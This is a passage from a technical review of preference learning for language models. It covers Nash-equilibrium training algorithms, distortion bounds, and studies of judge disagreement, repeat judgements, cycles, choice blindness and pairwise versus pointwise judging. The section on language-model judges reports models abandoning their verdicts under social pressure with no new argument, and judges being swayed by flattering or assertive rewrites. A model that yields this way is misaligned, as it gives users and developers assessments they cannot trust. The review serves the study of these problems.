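1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ).
2. Draw one answer from the current policy and an opponent's answer from the mixture.
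3. Ask the preference model how likely the first answer is to beat the second.
4. Make answers that do well against the mixture more likely: π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

Suppose the current policy for the 60% loop gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference policy gives all three equally often, λ is 0.1 and η is 1. Mixing the two policies lowers A to 57.3% and raises B and C to 21.3% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 46.4% and C 53.6%. C wins most often because it usually beats A, which the mixture gives most often. The update then gives 57.3% for A, 20.6% for B and 22.1% for C. Repeated rounds with suitably shrinking step sizes lead to one third each.

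This calculation uses exact win rates for every possible answer. A language model has far too many answers for that, so the practical version works with the sampled pairs. It changes the probability of the sampled answer y in proportion to

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where y′ is the opponent's answer. Subtracting one half makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

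For the exact version, Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds with suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8 / [λ²(T + 1)]. With λ = 0.1, about 8,000 rounds guarantee a divergence below 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 800,000 rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, but the proof assumes that each answer's probability can change separately, which is not true of a neural network.

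### Later algorithms

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the constant small updates with a series of large batches. In each round, an answer's reward is its win rate against the current policy. A loss much like DPO's then fits the next policy to these rewards, with the current policy as the reference. The practical version is close to running DPO repeatedly, using only pairs in which GPT-4 judges one answer the clear winner.

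The method targets the game without a KL penalty, and only the average of its policies converges to the equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues call deploying that average unrealistic and rely instead on a guarantee of steady improvement. An exact step maximises the win rate against the current policy minus a penalty for moving away from it. Keeping the current policy would give a win rate of one half and no penalty, so the new policy's win rate must be at least one half plus its penalty. Rosset and colleagues also prove that the error in approximating this step shrinks as the batch grows, if the model is flexible enough to represent the target.

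However, a policy that beats the previous version is not necessarily closer to the equilibrium. Training can go in a loop, where each policy beats the one before it but the last is identical to the first. Rosset and colleagues suggest using validation data to choose the best version, and note that adding the penalty from Nash-MD could make the latest policy converge.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) keeps the KL penalty and updates the policy twice per round. The first update produces a trial policy. The algorithm then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them to make the real update from the round's starting policy. In a loop, the real update therefore responds to the opponent's anticipated next policy, which counteracts the circling.

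The bound on this method's divergence from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ηλ every round, so it falls exponentially, whereas Nash-MD's bound falls like 1/T. Random errors in the measured win rates don't slow this down, but they leave an error that grows with their variance and with 1/λ. Zhou and colleagues also show how to carry out each update as a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, so no round requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

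But the theorem limits η to roughly one divided by twice the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers and λ = 0.1, the bound shrinks by 0.005% per round and takes about 14,000 rounds to halve. A language model has far more possible answers, so the guaranteed rate is practically zero, although actual training may go much faster. Zhou and colleagues list the two updates per round and the separate parameter for each answer as limitations.

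A successor, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), removes the penalty and proves that, after an initial phase, the latest policy converges exponentially to the original equilibrium. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. This excludes any prompt with a majority winner, or with an answer so bad that no equilibrium policy would give it.

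### How much average value can be lost

Not losing to any other policy is a different goal from giving people answers they value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far apart the two can be. They suppose that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(κ · [value of A − value of B]). People's values may differ in any way. The distortion of a training method is

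highest achievable average value / average value achieved,

for the worst possible population and unlimited comparisons. If a KL limit applies, the numerator counts only policies within the limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

When each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 for large κ. To see why, let κ be 4.6. Suppose about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Members of the minority choose the special answer 99% of the time, and members of the majority choose it 39% of the time, which averages to 50%. All other pairs split evenly too. The labels are coin flips whichever answer is special, so a method can only guess, and with many answers it will nearly always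 guess wrong. Yet the special answer has an average value of 0.187 and the others only 0.081, a ratio of 2.3.

The cause is that the logistic function is curved, so a person who cares ten times as much about a choice doesn't move the win rate ten times as far. Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, because the minority would repeatedly choose the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that rarely gives an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote, including both Nash learning and reward fitting.

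Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. The proof takes a few lines. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average value. For any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ · (u/4 − s·v), where s = [σ(κ) − 1/2] / κ.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and s is its average slope between 0 and κ. Let u be a person's value for the Nash policy's answer and v their value for the best policy's answer. Averaged over people and answers, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too. The best policy's average value is therefore at most 1/(4s) times the Nash policy's, which is the formula above.

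Reward-based training has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, it always gives the answer with the highest Borda score, and its worst-case distortion is at least about κ when κ is large. The upper bound is the square of the Nash bound:

| κ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Reward-based training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
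| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25 |

With a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in κ. Suppose κ is 10 and nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 0.02% of people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost every comparison involves C, and A and B nearly always lose to it. But the minority lifts B's win rate slightly above A's (0.025% against 0.022%), so B receives a higher reward. If the reference policy almost never gives C, the KL limit prevents training from making C common but still allows it to shift probability between A and B. Training then favors B, although A's average value is 500 times as high.

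In this example, judges have to see C more than 20,000 times as often as A or B, while the reference policy hardly ever produces C. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference policy, as they often roughly do in practice. They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not independent draws. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the mismatch between the source of the compared answers and the reference policy more closely for a version of RLHF with clipped rewards, and they call RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in the subtitle.

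Worst cases may also be a poor guide to ordinary populations. For the two groups described earlier, in which 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives A, and the distortion is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) estimates distortion from the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. It simulates one error-free choice per person, for which κ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups still averaged only 1.28, partly because a KL limit kept all policies, including the ideal one, fairly close to an even split between the coffees.

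### Cost and errors in the preference model

A preference model judges answers in pairs, so ranking several answers takes more evaluations than with a reward model. Nash-MD must also generate an opponent's answer for each answer it trains on. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium takes more care to design than one that does ordinary maximisation, and that its updates must be conservative for the final policy to converge.

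The guarantees also concern the preferences the model has learned, which may differ from the judges' own. Small errors in these preferences can change the equilibrium a great deal. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the correct mixture plays each one third of the time. If the model instead estimates that A beats B 53% of the time, the computed mixture plays C 60% of the time. The harm is limited here, because under the judges' actual preferences even the wrong mixture wins at least 49.6% of the time against any opponent.

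It is more worrying if the preference model is wrong about which of two answers the majority prefers. A few mislabelled comparisons can turn a consistent ranking of three answers into a loop, and Nash learning will then mix all three instead of choosing the best one. A single reward cannot represent a loop, so it would average this one away. A preference model's ability to represent loops is therefore an advantage only if the loops come from real preferences.

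### Random answers and minority preferences

In a mixed equilibrium, the model can answer the same question differently each time. This is welcome when someone asks for a poem but not when they ask about a drug dose. However, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, an equilibrium policy uses only answers from a top group. A majority prefers each answer in this group to every answer outside it. The policy may not use every answer in the group. In one of their examples, four answers form a single loop, and the equilibrium policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

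They regard mixing as a benefit, because a policy that always gives the same answer suppresses minority preferences. Munos and colleagues make a similar argument using an example with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers B to A, the second A to C and the third C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, while pure reward maximisation always gives A. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third of the population, reward maximisation switches to always giving B, but the equilibrium probabilities change by only a few percentage points.

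An equilibrium policy mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives the majority's choice. When no two answers tie, any mixture must contain at least three answers, so on a question with only two, the minority's answer keeps some probability only through the KL penalty.

Liu, Long and colleagues reply that a majority winner becomes very unlikely as the number of answers grows, so the result should usually be a mixture. But if a small panel of judges has no majority winner only by chance, the resulting mixture is diverse without reflecting any lasting division in the population.

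A developer who knows something about each user can serve minorities more directly. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy whose mixture of answers depends on the user's groups, and prove that it achieves the κ/2 bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. On the coffee ratings, Nash learning with a single mixture for everyone gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.28. The group-dependent policy lowered this to 1.08, and serving everyone a random coffee lowered it to 1.12.

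## Observed data: disagreement, repeat judgements and cycles

How much the mathematical results matter in practice depends on how real judges behave. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they provide little evidence about this. The evidence comes from the few datasets in which several people judged the same pair, one person judged the same pair twice, or the compared pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A.

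### How often two judges agree

The best-known figures come from two OpenAI projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group for InstructGPT without a screening test. This group produced no training data, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time.

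Anthropic's figure is lower. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the data behind HH-RLHF, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure doesn't measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Anthropic selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

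How often people agree depends heavily on which pairs they compare. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same policy, and on about 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of their disagreement therefore came from oversights that discussion could correct, although one researcher may also have persuaded another.

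The agreement rate limits how well any reward model can predict a single choice. If two judges agree 73% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if judges are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair splits 84 to 16. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show whether these models were close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

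Newer papers often report kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs and could declare a tie. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48, and all three gave different verdicts on only one pair. Two much larger datasets, described next, have kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. Kappa depends on which options judges have and how often they use each one, so these numbers don't show whether agreement has risen since 2022.

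### What judges disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been published with only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judges each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five judges, who scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so a preference is the difference between two scores. A pair counts as divergent if judges preferred different answers, unless every judge reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Each answer had at least one judge who strongly preferred it in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

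These rates alone don't rule out simple noise. If four judges each independently picked the better answer 88% of the time, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of divergent pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. To check the categories, three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

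| Class | Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
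| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the judges split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve individual taste or an unclear task, and that treating dissenting labels as noise is therefore a mistake.

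The sample shows that divergent pairs usually contain a difference on which sensible people could disagree. It is weaker evidence that this difference caused the disagreement, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the judges. If a tired judge picks at random between a long answer and a short one, the result can look like a dispute about length. Judges can also disagree for different reasons when an answer contains an error, because one may miss it and another may notice it but consider it unimportant.

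### When the same person judges twice

Few datasets show how often people contradict their own earlier choices. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model had written both answers, one with access to facts about the user and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

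They preferred the same answer 51 out of 75 times, or 68%. The other 24 cases were not all reversals, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few judgements, that gap could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from 57% to 77% even if all 75 judgements were independent.

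Comparing this rate with the InstructGPT labellers' 27% disagreement would not show how much disagreement is persistent, because the rule for estimating that needs both rates from the same pairs. Disagreement between people could not be measured on these pairs, because each was built around one person's memories and nobody else could judge it.

The researchers responded to the low repeat rate by testing their reward models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Anthropic had similarly discarded every comparison that the crowdworker marked with the weakest level of preference in 2022. Filtering this way removes many unreliable labels. It also removes the pairs on which judges are closest to indifferent, so the remaining choices will tend to be more one-sided and the fitted reward gaps larger.

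Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the consistency of ratings in PRISM, where people score answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person gave an identical prompt and answer scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference in 25 of these cases, and that people had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. In PluriHarms, ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

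The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels from inconsistent annotators would average out their random errors, but not a shared lean towards "harmless".

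There are two reasons for caution about the 18.6%. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, and part of the link between consistency and severity may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The figure also can't be applied to pairwise comparisons, because someone who rates more generously on Tuesday than on Monday changes every rating but may still prefer the same answer in every pair.

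Reliability is easier to measure when the right answer is known. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Logistic curves fitted to each person's choices gave values for choice sharpness from 0.45 to 2.70. The standard loss would treat the most and least reliable of these people alike. Response times also gave information about the size of the gap between the bars, while a single choice gave almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. This may not hold for long written answers.

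### Estimates of label noise in public datasets

Since repeat judgements are rare, some researchers estimate noise from the labels alone. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels | Flagged |
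|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last row more likely reflects the format of the data than the quality of the labels in SHP, which come from votes on Reddit. Taken literally, it would mean that those labels are barely better than coin flips. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers, each with its own label. The first three datasets contain scores for single answers, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. If a poor answer beat a terrible one, the label "preferred" is correct for the pair, but a classifier that sees only the poor answer will flag the label as wrong.

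A flag also shows only that a label is hard to predict from the others. If 70% of judges like short answers and 30% like long ones, the classifier may flag the minority's sincere choices. It also cannot detect an error that most judges share. The percentages are useful for deciding which labels to check by hand, but they don't measure how often judges chose against their own considered view.

### Cycles in votes on chatbots

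If judges disagree this much, their pooled choices might form loops that no reward can reproduce. Xing tested this on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The items being compared are therefore whole models rather than answers to one prompt.

Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, so each of the other 43 pairs closes a loop. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds would sum to zero around each loop.

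They never sum to exactly zero in practice, because each win rate comes from about 200 votes and includes some luck. The test measures whether the sums are further from zero than luck would make them:

1. Convert each pair's win rate into log odds.
2. Split the log odds, as in Xing's formula for the loss, into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder.
3. Calculate the cyclic share, which is the remainder's part of the total squared log odds, with each pair weighted by its votes.
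4. Fit the Bradley-Terry model, use it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes with the same number per pair, and calculate the cyclic share of each.

The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2%. The simulated votes, which have no true cycles, averaged 2.5%, and only about 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result.

The departure from a single score is real on this test but very small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that Xing's formula predicts. Luck accounts for more than half of the measured loss, and Xing puts the true loss at roughly 0.0013 bits. A single score would lose about that much on a loop in which each answer beats the next 52% of the time. No single loop of three models stood out, so the evidence for a departure comes from the total.

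The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, p rose to 0.06 on the same pairs. When the minimum number of votes also admitted pairs with fewer decisive votes, the excess was no longer significant. Half-wins pull every win rate towards 50%, and Xing sees ties as uninformative labels that dilute the signal. But a tie can also be a considered judgement that two answers are equally good, and dropping it then exaggerates the differences between models. With ties left out, the finding held when Xing changed the minimum to 50 or 200 votes per pair.

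The test also does not show that any visitor has intransitive preferences. The votes come from different people asking different questions, and pooling them can break the loop condition even when everyone agrees. Suppose that models A, B and C are equally good on half of all prompts, and that on the other half A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly on each kind of prompt. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, so a single set of scores would predict that A beats C 83% of the time. The actual rate is 74%. A test with enough votes would reject the assumption that each model has a single score, even though C never scores above A on any prompt and the majorities form no cycle.

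Some visitors judge more carefully than others, which could have the same effect if careful visitors happened to vote more on some pairs than on others. To find intransitive preferences in one person, a developer would need that person to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, preferably more than once.

### Cycles in the choices of language models

This experiment is much cheaper with language models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. For each instruction, each judge compared every pair of answers from three chatbots. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They repeated this for four sets of three chatbots.

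GPT-4-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of how much the chatbots differed in quality. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing.

Much of this comes from position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice for at least one of the three pairs. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging the two orders gives a tie, and tiny fluctuations then decide the winner. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order never changed its choice, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking the judge to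 reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, the cycles mostly disappeared, and they found no three of the 20 chatbots that beat each other in a circle. The win rates still departed slightly from the Bradley-Terry percentages. For example, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. But reward models are fitted to answers, not chatbots, so the rates for single instructions are the relevant ones for training.

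Both judges are old, and newer models are probably more consistent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, pairs of questions and had them choose one from each pair to answer. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. After the researchers excluded six models with strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a second experiment, with tasks from real occupations, excluding models with strong position bias left no significant trend. Both experiments tested which tasks models chose to do, so they are only indirect evidence about how consistently the same models would judge answers.

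Cycles in a model's choices may also be systematic rather than random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. They tested for violations of strong transitivity, which any single score satisfies if every item has the same kind of independent noise. The violations were larger than such a score could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

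Chawla and colleagues propose that Condorcet's explanation of cycles also applies within a single model. They suggest that the model follows one of several consistent orderings each time it chooses, and that the mixture produces the cycles. They fitted up to five orderings per model. The mixture usually predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on traffic dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the traffic dilemmas also split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favoured people of high status such as doctors and executives.

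A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which is confusion about a fact. The mixture also doesn't explain every violation of strong transitivity, since Gemma 3 12B's choices violated it even on the three of the four tasks where the mixture had a single ordering. The researchers add that noise shared between related items could look like a mixture, and their method doesn't separate the two.

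## Experiments on human and model judges

It is hard to tell what causes disagreements and cycles just by counting them. Some researchers have therefore changed one thing about the judging task, such as the question format or the order of the answers, and measured how the verdicts change.

### Showing people the answer they rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a method from a 2005 psychology experiment. In that experiment, people chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

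Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, shown side by side and in random order. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the participant had to explain the choice. Six of these pages showed the answer the participant had chosen, and four showed the rejected one. The answers had no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the other answer in the pair.

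People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to sort the explanations by content:

| Content of the explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Matches the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

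In one trial, a participant compared two answers to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% does not measure errors in preference labels. People made their original choices before the swap, with both answers in view, and an ordinary pipeline would have stored those choices correctly. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show how stable the choices were. In the third row, the reasons fitted the answer the person had actually picked, which suggests that many of the choices had a basis. Those participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely.

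Nine participants also noticed the swapping but didn't object to any swap, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have found the two answers hard to tell apart, since Wu excluded only pairs with almost identical wording.

The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. People readily defended an answer they had rejected, and these defences were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that someone holds the preference it describes. Asking judges to confirm a choice would also catch few misclicks if the form displayed only one answer. Wu goes further and argues that people construct preferences while answering. Earlier experiments support this, since swaps changed people's later choices of faces and even their voting intentions, but Wu did not test for such changes here. (The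 same paper's experiment with corrupted labels measures the damage that wrong labels do, not how common they are.)

### The same trick on language models

Wu then had fifteen language models judge 200 pairs from the same dataset and give reasons. The next message took one of three forms. The first calmly congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. The second named the model's choice correctly but insisted that the other answer was much better. The third, a control, named the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

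Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Social pressure was far more effective. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time, although the message contained no new argument.

The models had an easier task than the people, because both answers and their own verdict were still in the conversation. To see what they relied on, Wu repeated the test with a first reply that gave the choice but no reasons. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Their choice was still visible, so these models had apparently been checking the message against their earlier reasons. Six models almost never accepted the false attribution in either version.

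Wu also reports that models gave in more often when their initial preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, and a model can be very confident in such a preference.

These results matter more for a pipeline in which judges reconsider their verdicts or see someone else's opinion than for one that asks each judge once. The fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also no longer current.

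### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

A developer who uses a language model as a judge can ask for a comparison or for two pointwise scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily an irrelevant feature sways each format. Their first experiment used existing answers to open-ended questions and four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families:

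1. The judge compares two answers in both orders, or scores each one separately from 1 to 7.
2. Another model rewrites the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. Its instructions forbid it to change any facts or correct any mistakes.
3. The judge repeats the evaluation. A flip means that the rewritten answer now wins.

Comparisons flipped about 35% of the time for each of the three styles, and scores flipped 9% to 10% of the time. The judges with about 70 billion parameters were no more resistant on average than those with 3 billion.

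Some flips are reasonable, because tone can be part of the quality of an open-ended answer. A low flip rate also doesn't always indicate a good judge, since one who gave every answer a 7 would never flip. A second experiment avoids both problems. Each of its 400 prompts included three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the judge had to consider only those instructions. When both answers followed all three and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. When an assertive answer broke one or two of the instructions, comparisons became much less accurate at picking the better answer, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

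Showing two answers side by side magnifies style because it draws the judge's attention to how they differ. If both are correct and complete, the most noticeable difference may be that one sounds more confident. A judge who sees only one answer has no plainer version to compare it with. Rating scales can also be too coarse to record small differences. Suppose a judge values two answers at 6.1 and 6.3, and the difference is due to tone. On a whole-number scale both get a 6, but in a comparison the second can win every time.

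Coarse scores hide real differences in the same way, which is the main argument for comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that separate scores were tied for 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices recovered differences the scores had missed.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge two good answers to each of 29 questions, both by scoring them out of 10 and by comparing them, 50 times each way. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, yet on the median question about 95% of a judge's comparisons gave the same verdict. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate tiny differences, but the results would look the same if the judges saw real differences that the scale had no room to show near its top. It is also unclear whether the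 labels A and B refer to particular answers or to positions, so some of the consistency could come from a habit of picking the same position.

The verdicts were much less stable on other questions. On 28% of them, more than a fifth of the comparisons went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 comparisons, on average, to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability.

Comparisons may work better than scores partly because of how models use the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which models that scored research papers gave mostly 6s and 7s, while comparisons were better at finding papers with many citations. In its own test against human scores, the advantage disappeared after recalibration, which suggests that the scores had ranked the papers about as well as comparisons did but were in the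 wrong part of the scale. However, recalibration cannot separate answers with identical scores.

Scores have their own biases. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), small changes to the order of the scoring guide, the score labels or the reference answer shifted a judge's scores.

### When people use both formats

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected direct comparisons of the answers in HelpSteer2. Annotators scored both answers, then chose the better one and stated how much better it was. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The difference between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. The correlation is high partly because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, and few would contradict a score they had just given.

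Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still had a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than scores do, but chance could explain part of the consistency. Each pair went to three to five annotators, and the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts. If annotators picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, all three would agree 25% of the time in a group of three, and at least three would always agree in a group of five.

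Comparisons and ratings can also conflict. In one example from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull, but the separate ratings did not favor it. Explanations of comparisons tended to be longer and to focus on the differences between the answers, which is consistent with the idea that seeing answers side by side draws attention to their differences. The two formats agreed on short answers when one was simply wrong. An irrelevant style distracted the models more in comparisons than in ratings, but these results don't show whether the same is true of people.

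### Which answer comes first

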